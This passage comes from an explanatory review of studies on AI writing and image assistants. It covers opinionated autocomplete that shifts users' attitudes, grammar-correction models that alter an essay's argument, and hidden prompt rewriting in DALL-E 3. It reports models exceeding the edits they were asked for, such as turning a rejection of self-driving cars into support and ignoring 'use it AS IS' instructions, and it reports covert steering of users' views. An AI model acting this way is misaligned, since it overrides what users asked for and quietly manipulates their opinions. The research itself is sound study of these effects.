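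Once a suggestion appeared, writers stopped asking what they thought about the subject and asked whether they agreed with the sentence. Many accepted anything that did not contradict their views. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", and ended up with a post about fake news, harassment and mental health. Writers accepted well-written suggestions even more readily. Another participant took the assistant's vocabulary as a sign of research and, after about four sentences, began pressing the tab key before reading each suggestion to the end.

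Accepting only the suggestions one agrees with is a poor safeguard against a one-sided assistant. A person who thinks that social media does slightly more good than harm can sincerely agree with five criticisms of it in a row and end up with a post far more negative than her opinion. To notice, she would have to think of the benefits that the assistant didn't suggest, but its suggestions interrupt her search through memory for them.

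**The writer personalises the idea.** People usually edited the sentences they accepted. They shortened them, replaced words they would not use and added examples from their own lives. One writer accepted a general statement that social media connects people, then felt a need to explain why they had said it and wrote about their own experience. The same writer was not sure that the benefits outweigh the harms, so they removed "overall" from the suggested sentence "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the claim that it is good for society.

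Rejected suggestions could also have an effect. One participant, whose view of social media was much darker than the one in the assistant's suggestions, began writing rebuttals to them. The opinions in the post were the participant's own, but the suggestions had determined which points it discussed. In this way, suggestions could influence people who never accept one.

The assistant selected the ideas participants saw, and they could choose only among those. They still felt in control because they could delete or change anything.

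### From suggested topics to the writers' own words

To see whether suggested ideas spread beyond the text that participants accepted, Bhat and colleagues used OpenAI models to sort suggestions and posts into 20 topics. In the group with the critical assistant, addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of suggestions and 14.5% of the final text. Participants had typed about half of that text themselves (7.5% of the final text).

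Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of including that topic in their post. When only the text they had typed themselves was counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Each suggestion was associated with about 4.4 more words on its topic in the finished post, and with about two more words of the writer's own.

These correlations probably overstate the assistant's influence. Autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so somebody who starts a sentence about addiction gets a suggestion about addiction, and the topic would have been in the post anyway. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The original experiment provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned participants to write alone or with an assistant. Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the critical assistant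 devoted more text to harms such as bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable assistant devoted more to benefits such as global connections. However, that comparison covers whole posts, including the suggestions people accepted. The evidence that suggestions also introduced topics into the words people wrote themselves comes from the correlations and from interviews in which participants described this effect. One said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own.

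None of this explains yet why people's opinions should follow their writing. Williams-Ceci, in the interview with Dolan, lists three possibilities:

- People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and adjust the belief to fit (cognitive dissonance).
- They may work out what they think from what they have just written, much as an outsider would (self-perception).
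- The arguments on one side may be fresher in their minds when the survey asks for an opinion (biased scanning).

The experiments were not designed to decide between these explanations, but the third, fresh arguments, best fits the people who accepted no suggestions. It requires only that a person has read the arguments, while dissonance and self-perception both require the person to have written something slanted. It also suggests a shorter effect, because the arguments will be less fresh after a week.

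The point at which a post becomes slanted is weak evidence of when or how the writer's opinion changed. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the posts were slanted from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues reason that if the assistant had persuaded people by argument, the slant should have grown as the arguments accumulated. But a writer who accepts a suggestion in her first sentence produces a slanted sentence whether or not she believes it.

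### Warnings before and debriefing after

In the experiment on four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on all three studies, said "nothing helped". The result surprised the researchers because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

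The account of reactive writing suggests why a warning may not reduce the shift. People who are warned to be careful would naturally check each suggestion before accepting it, but participants were already doing that. The suggestion about cruel and unusual punishment cites a real clause of the Constitution, so a careful reader will find no mistake in it. Readers also need the case for the other side, which a warning does not supply. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a simple test would be to replace the warning with two or three opposing arguments and see whether the shift shrinks.

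The warning's wording may also have mattered. Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would direct attention to errors rather than one-sidedness. Naaman's description is closer to an explicit statement that the AI would be biased. The study could also have missed a small benefit, because it divided 1,097 people among several conditions and four topics. But a safeguard meant to make biased suggestions acceptable needs a large benefit, and the study showed no sign of one.

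These participants learned of the bias within minutes, but knowing where their opinions had come from did not restore their earlier ones. This matters just as much for products that reveal their changes only afterwards.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether an intervention has to appear next to the biased suggestion to work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes something close to this, a display that shows people how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion as they write. Participants who thought aloud while using it said it helped them monitor what they were reusing and decide when to paraphrase. It might do little against an attitude shift, though, because Bhat's interviewees paraphrased without any such display and still kept the assistant's ideas. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that the starting idea is his. This at least addresses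 the right step, since he finishes searching his memory before a suggestion can interrupt him, but none of the three studies tested it.

### How long the shift lasts

All of these surveys took place soon after participants finished writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably transient, but did not measure how long it lasted. When 1,469 of their participants later returned for a debriefing that explained the findings, the researchers asked only for comments and did not ask about social media again. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the essay, but did not follow up weeks later. It is therefore unknown whether biased autocomplete causes a lasting change in preferences.

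*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that nearly all experiments measured persuasion immediately and that longer follow-ups are rare. Those that exist show that an AI's influence can last. The survey cites Costello and colleagues, who found that talking with GPT-4 about conspiracy theories reduced people's belief in them, and that the reduction persisted at follow-ups about ten days and two months later. Teng and colleagues found that five-minute chats with a bot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did so for two weeks. In both studies, the AI was trying to change a person's mind in a direct conversation, which gives that person more to remember than an autocomplete suggestion does.

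Writing an argument can itself change the writer's views. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), people wrote or debated from a political perspective opposite to their own. Two to six weeks later, their stated positions were still shifted towards that perspective, though by less than at first. Their hostility towards the other side had also dropped, but this effect had largely worn off among those who had only written. Participants in that study argued a whole case and knew that it was not theirs, whereas the autocomplete writers believed that they were expressing their own views. Experiments with false feedback, described in a later section, also lead people to take an opinion to be their own, and they have found lasting changes.

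### Would an ordinary assistant do the same?

The closest test of ordinary assistants suggests that the effect is short-lived. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value.

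The researchers measured how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others. For each chat group, they took the change since the first dilemma and subtracted the change among people who had read the summary. With all three models, chatting moved people towards personal values, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences were close to zero.

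A model can thus shift what people report even without instructions to take sides, and it can shift many of them in the same direction. The shift disappeared within one task, similar to the short-lived changes in job ratings that Simon and colleagues found. However, 50 people per group is too few to rule out a small lasting effect. The new dilemma may also have made people stop thinking about the old considerations sooner than they would have with time alone. Participants also had conversations about values rather than receiving completions while writing an essay on a political question.

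The three linked studies don't show whether autocomplete itself changes what users want, because all of them used assistants with a built-in opinion. Bhat and colleagues warn that the persuasive effects may depend on that opinion. Jakesch and colleagues expect commercial assistants to have less definite opinions, which should make their influence weaker. They also point out that their participants used the assistant once, whereas millions of people use the same commercial model every day. It is unknown whether small shifts add up over repeated use or fade between uses. The experiments also used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models write much better. People gave polished prose as one reason for accepting suggestions, so newer assistants may be more influential at the same degree of slant.

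An ordinary assistant might also make people more certain of opinions they already hold. Without the extra hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued firmly. An assistant that did this would give a critic of social media more criticism and an enthusiast more praise. The resulting shifts in opinion would cancel out, so an experiment that compared only group averages would miss them. The model's own leanings would show mostly when writers had given little indication of their view, as when GPT-4o suggested Christmas to people who had not yet named a festival. To detect both effects, researchers would need to measure each person's opinion well before the writing task, as in the experiment on four topics, and again some weeks after it.

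## Grammar correction that changes what an essay says

Grammar correction is a cleaner test than autocomplete of whether an assistant keeps to its task. Autocomplete supplies ideas while a person is still working out what to say, whereas someone who asks for a finished text to be corrected has already decided what to say and has told the assistant what kind of help they want. The original text also shows what the writer said before the assistant edited it.

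Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) ran two studies for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. In one, language models edited essays that people had written before such tools were common. In the other, people wrote an essay with or without access to a model. The researchers conclude that models alter the meaning of people's writing even when asked only to fix the grammar. The studies provide good evidence that models rewrite too freely, but the evidence about grammar correction is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

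### 86 essays and their writers' own revisions

The essays come from an earlier project, *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), in which 86 people, most of them students in Pittsburgh, each wrote an opinion piece on whether self-driving cars benefit society. A few days later, they revised their essays using comments from a writing instructor. Abdulhai and colleagues date the essays to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the second drafts show how the writers changed their own work without a language model.

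This is a baseline for revising an essay, which involves more than correcting its grammar. The instructor's comments were often about content. In a published sample, the instructor tells the writer that their position is unclear and that "Your essay does not include a rebuttal." Kashefi and colleagues counted 1,627 sentence-level revisions between the first and second drafts. Of these, 997 changed the content and only 125 fixed spelling or grammar.

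Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to three smaller commercial models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Claude Haiku. They used five instructions, one each for revising the essay, revising it for grammar, finishing it, expanding on it and making "minimal" edits. The "minimal" label is misleading, because that instruction told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which allows it to change every sentence. In the main version of the study, the models also received the instructor's comments with all five instructions.

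### Two measures of how far a text has moved

The first measure uses sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that Agarwal and colleagues used to compare Indian and American essays. The numbers work like coordinates, and texts with similar meanings should be close together, so "These cars are dangerous" is closer to "Such vehicles are unsafe" than to "Dinner is ready". Because there are hundreds of coordinates, Abdulhai and colleagues reduced them to a two-dimensional map with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the texts differ most. Each edit is an arrow on this map from the first draft to the edited one. Longer arrows mean larger shifts, and parallel arrows mean that different essays shift in the same way.

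The second measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares only how often each word occurs. An editor might change "cars are not safe" to "cars are very safe". Each word makes up a quarter of its sentence. Averaged over the two sentences, "cars", "are" and "safe" each have a share of ¼, while "not" and "very" each have ⅛. The divergence adds up how far each sentence departs from that average. The three shared words contribute nothing. "Not" contributes ½ × ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ⅛) = ⅛, and so does "very", for a total of 0.25. The divergence ranges from 0, for texts with identical word frequencies, to 1, for texts with no words in common.

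Word counts can miss a complete reversal. "I trust computers, not drivers" and "I trust drivers, not computers" have a divergence of 0. (The study's charts label its values as distances, which may mean that they are square roots of the divergence. They are safer for comparing editors than for estimating what share of the words an editor replaced.)

### Long arrows in the same direction

The arrows on the map were short and pointed in many directions when the writers revised their own essays, but longer and mostly parallel when the models made general revisions. Of the models, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku moved them least. The word counts show the same gap between writers and models. The writers' own revisions typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48.

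The shared direction is partly a change of style. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the writers changed the share of each type of word by less than about 5%. If a model replaces "I" and "my roommate" with impersonal prose in every essay, all the essays will move the same way on the map, even if the model keeps every argument.

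Some essays lost their original argument when they were edited. One writer ended a sceptical essay by saying that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and that time and energy would be better spent on ordinary cars and on educating drivers. The most obvious mistake in that paragraph was "Time and energy is". Under the grammar instruction, GPT-5 mini limited the writer's verdict to "the near term" and recommended "continuing cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies", which turned a rejection of the technology into a case for patience with it. When the writer revised the essay, they left their original final paragraph unchanged.

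Abdulhai and colleagues believe the models were pulling the essays towards support for self-driving cars, but another of their published examples suggests a pull towards caution. An enthusiast had written that traffic incidents "could eventually cease" because of self-driving cars. After GPT-5 mini's grammar edit, the cars could only "substantially reduce" crashes, and the essay had gained worries about hacking and job losses. Two essays are too few to show which way the models lean. The researchers say the models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count of how many of the 86 essays had their conclusions changed.

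### The same edits without the instructor's comments

A model told to correct an essay's grammar, and also given a comment that the essay lacks a rebuttal, has two conflicting requests. If it adds a rebuttal, it has arguably followed the comment. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the study without the comments, which is the fairer test of grammar correction. The table shows the average change in word counts.

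| Editor | Grammar instruction only | Grammar instruction and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| The writers themselves | not tested | about 0.2 to 0.3 |

Without the comments, the models' grammar edits changed the vocabulary about as much as the writers' own revisions did. They also shifted the embeddings only slightly, by 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.35 and 0.24 for the "minimal" rewrites without comments. Much of the apparent damage from grammar correction therefore seems to come from requests in the comments for changes beyond grammar.

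The models still overstepped. The writers in the last row were revising claims, evidence and reasoning, and very few of their changes corrected grammar. An editor who only corrects mistakes should score well below them. A human copy editor given the same grammar instruction would have been a better comparison, but the study did not include one.

When instructions allow broader rewriting, models apparently change an essay a lot with or without critical comments. Removing the comments slightly increased Gemini's shift on the "minimal" rewrites and slightly reduced GPT-5 mini's. For general revisions, the models added even more emotional language without the comments.

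One essay shows why. In the first draft, the writer described a car accident that injured a roommate's friends, weighed the arguments and ended up "wary" of self-driving cars, but didn't say what society should do about them. In the second draft, the writer argued that society should not popularise them, partly because they would make people less mindful and eliminate jobs. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the first draft instead supported "continued development and careful integration". Both revisions added the missing position, so the writer's own revision also changed the essay's message substantially. But the writer could draw on their own opinion, while GPT-5 mini had to infer one from a draft that didn't contain it.

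### When a distance counts as a change of meaning

Zhivar Sourati and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that models make writing styles more alike but keep the core content. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of texts, and 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. Variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%.

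The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Researchers usually scale embeddings to a length of 1 and measure similarity as the cosine of the angle between them, so two embeddings 0.3 apart have a similarity of 1 − 0.3² ÷ 2 = 0.955. Abdulhai and colleagues found a shift of about 0.3 for "minimal" rewrites, which could pass as preserved meaning in the other study. The same shift looks large on a map of 86 essays about one topic because the essays all start out close together. This comparison is rough, because a flattened map hides some of the distance and the two teams used different texts and models.

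Neither number measures whether the writer's position stayed the same. Embeddings reflect a text's topic and style as well as its claims, and "we should ban these cars" and "we should not ban these cars" make opposite claims in nearly the same words. The change from rejecting self-driving cars to rejecting them for now might barely move the embedding, while a heavy change of style that kept every claim could produce a long arrow. To measure changes in meaning, researchers would have to list the claims in each draft and check which ones an edit had removed, weakened or added.

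### Essays on money and happiness

Nobody asked the 86 writers what they thought of the models' edits. An edit that a writer would reject doesn't cause an output shift, so the editing study shows how models change a text but not what people end up submitting.

In the second study, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model and had the other 45 write without one. Many of those with access barely used it, or used it only to look things up or get advice. Before analysing the results, the researchers therefore split the 55 into heavy and light users, based on their conversations with the model, their essays and the participants' own estimates of how much the model had contributed. Judging from the reported statistics, about 26 were heavy users.

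Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay was for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the essays written without a model were neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The study randomly assigned access to a model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more inclined to let the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. The randomised comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as people without a model, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 would be about 33%, which a study of this size could easily miss.

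Two of the published conversations led to neutral essays in different ways. One heavy user asked for an introduction with their own thesis, that people need some money for basic needs but money alone does not bring true happiness. The researchers describe the resulting essay as neutral and balanced, but its position came from the user. Another heavy user asked for an objective opening, then a more subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both, and then told the model to "reach a conclusion". That user never stated a view, so the model supplied the essay's position.

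Light users' essays resembled those of people without a model, both on the embedding map and in the writers' own ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that people can avoid the distortion by asking a model only for information or advice. That may be true, but light users also chose how much to use the model, and people who care about their own wording are probably less likely to let a model write for them.

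### Satisfied, but not in their own voice

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than people who wrote without a model did. They were about as satisfied, and they did not report significantly less struggle. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a paradox, but it makes sense if satisfaction depends on having a competent essay to hand in. Participants received eight dollars to write about a topic they had not chosen, and many may not have minded sounding like someone else.

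The ratings are also relevant to whether assistants change users' preferences. Most people in the opinionated autocomplete experiments did not notice that the suggestions were slanted, but people in this study noticed that the essay did not sound like them. They must still have had a sense of how they normally write, and one session with the model had evidently not replaced it with the model's style. The study did not follow anyone long enough to show whether months of such essays would.

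The study contains no evidence of an attitude shift, because the researchers did not measure what participants thought about money and happiness before or after they wrote. For the same reason, the claim that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions goes beyond the data. The study found only that the essays differed, and the heavy users were a partly self-selected group.

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied a higher-stakes setting, the reviews that decide which papers a leading AI conference accepts. They compared about 9,000 reviews that a detection tool had classified as AI-generated with the same number of human reviews of the same papers. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, 4.43 versus 4.13 on a ten-point scale, and commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility. Differences between the papers can't explain these results, but the reviewers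 who had a model write their reviews may already have been more lenient or had less to say.

### Telling a model to leave the rest alone

Grammar correction researchers use the term "overcorrection" for changes that go beyond fixing mistakes. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer and larger than the ones that edited the essays. When the models were told only to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, their precision was often below 45%, meaning that fewer than 45% of their changes matched human annotators' corrections. Some of the other changes were probably legitimate alternatives, but the typical ones were synonyms, stylistic polish and rephrased clauses.

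Karpo and Chernodub then added the kind of instruction that the "minimal" condition in the essay study lacked: "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase." Six of the seven models scored higher on a measure that combines precision with the share of errors caught and gives precision more weight. But the share of errors the models caught fell by 6 to 22 percentage points. Worked examples recovered part of that loss for most models. With its best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.3 on a standard test, close to the 78.7 scored by the best single model trained specifically for the task.

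Overcorrection therefore depends partly on what people ask for, and a user who types "fix the grammar" has not ruled out other changes. The test used separate sentences and did not check whether an essay's conclusion kept its meaning. Still, a model that leaves correct phrases alone is unlikely to add "in the near term" to a conclusion that had no mistake in it.

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, have one model correct the same text several times and keep only the edits that recur. This filters out changes that the model makes by chance. It would do less against changes the model makes consistently. If a model softened firm conclusions every time, for example, the vote would keep those edits. The parallel arrows in the essay study suggest that many of the unwanted changes are consistent.

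A third approach breaks an edit into pieces that the writer can judge. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) studied how to make rude or unclear arguments fit for a discussion, a task in which edits can easily change the meaning. They observed that models tend to scatter small changes that depend on one another, so a writer who rejects one may be left with a broken sentence. Human editors more often combine related changes into one. The researchers trained a small model by rewarding edits that passed three checks: the sentence stayed close to the original in embedding space, it remained fluent, and the pattern of deletions and additions looked like a human editor's. They also rewarded the model according to how appropriate the whole argument became. After several rounds of editing, the arguments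 were almost as appropriate as those from a model that rewrote everything.

The check on meaning is loose. Ziegenbein and colleagues set the similarity threshold at about 0.68, low enough for 99% of the human edits in their reference collection to pass, and a single inserted "not" might well pass too. The main protection is that the writer can accept or reject each edit separately. A writer who gets back a whole corrected essay has to compare it with the original to find out that "in the near term" is new, whereas a separate suggestion would show them those words. They might still accept it. Bhat's interviewees kept suggestions because they "weren't wrong", and a qualification in a confident essay rarely looks wrong. Ziegenbein and colleagues took their arguments from existing collections of online debates, so the writers had no chance to accept or reject edits.

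## Image prompts rewritten without the user's knowledge

Someone who asks for a picture usually gets only the picture, whereas a writer who gets back a corrected essay can compare it with the draft. If the system rewrote the request first, the user can't tell whether an unexpected detail came from the rewriting or from the image model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured the harm from this hidden step. They gave people a picture to copy, so they knew what each user was trying to make.

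### Copying a picture in ten attempts

In December 2023, the researchers randomly gave each participant one of 15 target images, such as a woman in a surgical mask with a basket of groceries or an abstract painting of crossed red and blue lines. Participants wrote a prompt describing the target, saw the image the system produced and tried again, at least ten times in 25 minutes. The target stayed on the screen throughout. Everyone earned four dollars, and the best fifth earned another eight. The analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

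The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of three OpenAI systems. The first was DALL-E 2, an older image model that takes a request as written. The second was its successor, DALL-E 3, in its standard form, in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote every request before it reached the image model. The third was DALL-E 3 with as little rewriting as the researchers could manage. No participant knew that the system might rewrite their requests.

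OpenAI offered no way to switch the rewriting off, so for the third group the researchers put a hidden instruction before each request, telling GPT-4 to "just use it AS IS". In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 still changed 59% of these requests. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the similarity between the requests and their final versions averaged 77 in this group and 44 in the group with standard rewriting. The experiment therefore compares light with heavy rewriting, and it probably understates the harm that rewriting itself does.

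### What the rewriting cost

The researchers scored each copy using CLIP, a model that produces embeddings of pictures. The score is the cosine similarity between the target's embedding and the copy's, with a maximum of 1. Because the same prompt produces a different picture each time, they generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged the scores.

How closely an image matches an assigned target is a useful measure of prompt rewriting, because a more attractive image scores no better unless it is also closer to the target.

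With light rewriting, DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2, but with standard rewriting it scored only 0.0069 higher. Standard rewriting therefore removed about 58% of the better model's advantage. Even the full advantage was modest, at 0.19 standard deviations. Average scores ranged from 0.67 for the hardest target to 0.89 for the easiest.

The researchers estimate the loss at 40% to 76%, but this interval looks too narrow. The gain of 0.0069 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), which implies a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.0135. Compared with a gain of 0.0164, that would be a loss of between about a fifth and nearly all of it. The direction of the effect is more certain. People with light rewriting did significantly better on their first, average and best attempts, and a second measure of similarity, designed to match human judgments more closely,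 gave the same ranking.

### Replaying the prompts

People who used DALL-E 3 with light rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than people who used DALL-E 2, and they got better pictures. The improvement could have come from the better model or from the fuller prompts. To separate the two effects, the researchers later reran both groups' prompts on both models.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on | Similarity compared with the first row |
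|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |

Only the model changes between the first and second rows, so it accounts for 51% of the gain (0.0084 of 0.0164). The researchers separately estimated the gain from the second row to the third, where only the prompts change, at 0.0079, or 48%. In the last row, the fuller prompts did little for a model that could not act on them.

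About half of the benefit of the upgrade thus depended on what users wrote, and in the standard system GPT-4 rewrote that text before the image model received it. Rewriting could also do harm indirectly. A participant who added "black gloves" and got a worse picture might drop the phrase, even though something GPT-4 added had caused the problem. This can't fully explain the gap, which was already there on the first attempt, before anyone had seen a result. People with standard rewriting didn't put in less detail either, since their prompts were about as long as those of the other DALL-E 3 group. The researchers could have measured the direct damage by replaying these people's original prompts with light rewriting, but they left this group out of the replay.

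A rewriter that cannot see the user's goal can still bring the image closer to it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), people also tried to reproduce goal images, using ten image models. When they refined their prompts, the new picture was closer to the goal only 62% of the time. A program that edited the first prompt without access to the goal could match more than half of the improvement. The loss in the 2023 experiment therefore probably has more to do with the kind of edits GPT-4 made than with its inability to see the goal.

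### What GPT-4 changed

Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 "often added extraneous details or subtly altered the intended meaning". They don't say how often, and they didn't test which changes made the results worse. Added detail could hurt when the user wants a sparse image. One participant asked for a mostly white painting with some red and blue splatter, "but not too much", and a rewriter that adds detail to short descriptions works against that request.

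OpenAI's *Image generation* guide shows a revised version of a request for a grey tabby cat hugging "an otter with an orange scarf". In the revision, the otter is wearing the scarf, both animals are "cute and friendly", and the picture has a "warm, heartwarming style". The first change settles an ambiguity, probably correctly. The others add a mood that the user didn't ask for. That mood would be wrong for someone trying to copy a solemn engraving, but it might delight a parent making a birthday card.

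The 2023 experiment provides no evidence about the parent. Its participants could see the target and were offered a bonus for matching it, so their goal could not shift towards whatever the system produced. The experiment measured how far rewriting led the system to misread a goal, but did not test whether rewriting changes a user's goal.

### When the user has only a rough idea

In the summer of 2025, Jahani and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same three systems, in which 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. This time, standard rewriting did no measurable harm. The quality score was 3.2% higher with rewriting, with an interval from −5.6% to 12.1%. According to the paper's abstract, rewriting can "modestly improve performance" when it suits the task, but this result is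 also compatible with no effect or a slight loss.

The researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare pairs of logos nearly 21 million times and choose the one that better satisfied the brief, so the result also doesn't show what the participants wanted. If a participant pictured a bare black outline of a pine tree and the rewriter added a sunset, the model could well choose the version with the sunset. The researchers tried human judges on about 19,000 pairs, but for some briefs the judges' agreement was close to chance. Nobody asked the participants what they had imagined at the start or whether they were happy with the final logo.

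*PromptSculptor* (2025) asked users to rate pictures made from their own requests. Twenty volunteers wrote 60 deliberately vague requests, full of abstract words and metaphors, and several systems turned them into pictures. The volunteers gave the highest ratings to a system that expands such requests automatically, and they needed the fewest changes with it before they were satisfied. The system may have guessed what they had in mind, or they may have come to like a picture quite unlike it. The study didn't record what they had in mind, so its results can't show which happened.

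People can also rate a picture highly when the system has misread the prompt. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a study in which researchers showed 48 people prompts and the resulting pictures, after secretly replacing part of some prompts with a nonsense word. When "raven" was replaced but the picture still looked as though it could contain a raven, average satisfaction was 4.9, compared with 4.6 for a different prompt that was left intact. When "leaves and flowers" was replaced, the difference was easier to see and average satisfaction was 2.6.

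Some evidence suggests that people copy what an image model shows them. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), participants sketched avatars after seeing an example design, and some used an image generator for ideas. The researchers scored each sketch, and the AI images its author had just viewed, for resemblance to the example. The two scores had a correlation of 0.56. One participant explained, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak". If people copy features from generated images, they could also copy features added by a prompt rewriter. However, the participants wrote their own prompts, and someone already stuck on the example would tend to request similar images and draw similar sketches. This may partly explain the correlation, as with the overlap between suggested and typed topics in the autocomplete study. The experiment also tested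 image generation as a whole, not prompt rewriting.

An obvious next step is to ask users directly. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gave people open tasks, such as picturing their ideal room, and its questionnaire includes the statement "The system led me away from what I wanted". Agreeing with it also means agreeing that the image did not match what the user had aimed for. Someone who was led away but came to like the new room would therefore have no reason to agree, and might not remember wanting anything else, like the participants in the social media experiment who misremembered their earlier opinions.

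A better test, which none of these studies ran, would first ask people to describe or sketch the room they want. Researchers would then randomly switch rewriting on or off for each person and have them choose between pictures with and without the rewriter's typical additions, both straight afterwards and some weeks later. If people with rewriting chose the additions more often than people without it both times, the rewriter would have changed what they want.

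### What users can see now

The system in the 2023 experiment is no longer current, but the practice has spread. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper on a new image model, says prompt rewriters are common among models published for anyone to use. It criticizes many of them for producing overlong text with redundant or invented details that "drift from the user's original intent", and presents its own rewriter as a translator of intent rather than "an enhancer of content". That distinction is hard to maintain, because the paper also credits its rewriter with large improvements on requests such as "add a title", where the user has not given the wording and the rewriter has to make it up.

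OpenAI has kept automatic prompt revision through several generations of models. As of September 2026, its guide covers the image model GPT Image 2.5 and chat models up to GPT-6 Astra. The tool's listed options include size, quality and file format, but none turns revision off. Developers can also send a prompt directly to the image model, and OpenAI doesn't mention any revision in that case in its guide.

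Some rewriting is meant to change the user's request rather than infer what they meant. Microsoft says its rewriting of DALL-E 3 prompts also serves safety, by reducing requests for things such as copyrighted characters, public figures and violence. A user who asks for a famous cartoon mouse may therefore get a generic one, and can't tell from the picture alone whether the request was changed deliberately or misinterpreted.

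Participants in the 2023 experiment had to start afresh with every prompt, but newer tools let users ask for changes to the picture they have just received. Users can therefore remove unwanted additions more easily once they spot them. Additions they don't notice may last longer, though, because the next version starts from a picture that already contains them.

In a chat, users can also ask about the prompt. When DALL-E 3 was new, *DEsignBench* (2023) found that longer, more detailed prompts generally produced better pictures, but recommended that users who wanted to change only a few words tell ChatGPT to repeat the prompt exactly. The *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, a page of advice for users, suggests asking the model for the prompt it used if the first few pictures are "not even close" to what the user wanted. That helps people who can see that something has gone wrong, but the parent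 with the birthday card likes the heartwarming otter and so has no reason to ask.

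## AI-written opinions that their authors approve

Someone may approve an assistant's version of their political opinion even if it differs from what they had in mind. In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a writer's approval ensures that the text conveys what they meant. Participants wrote down their opinion, then read and edited a model's version of it and chose between the two. Most preferred the model's version, although it made them look more extreme and more confident to readers than their own text did.

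### Editing the draft and choosing a version

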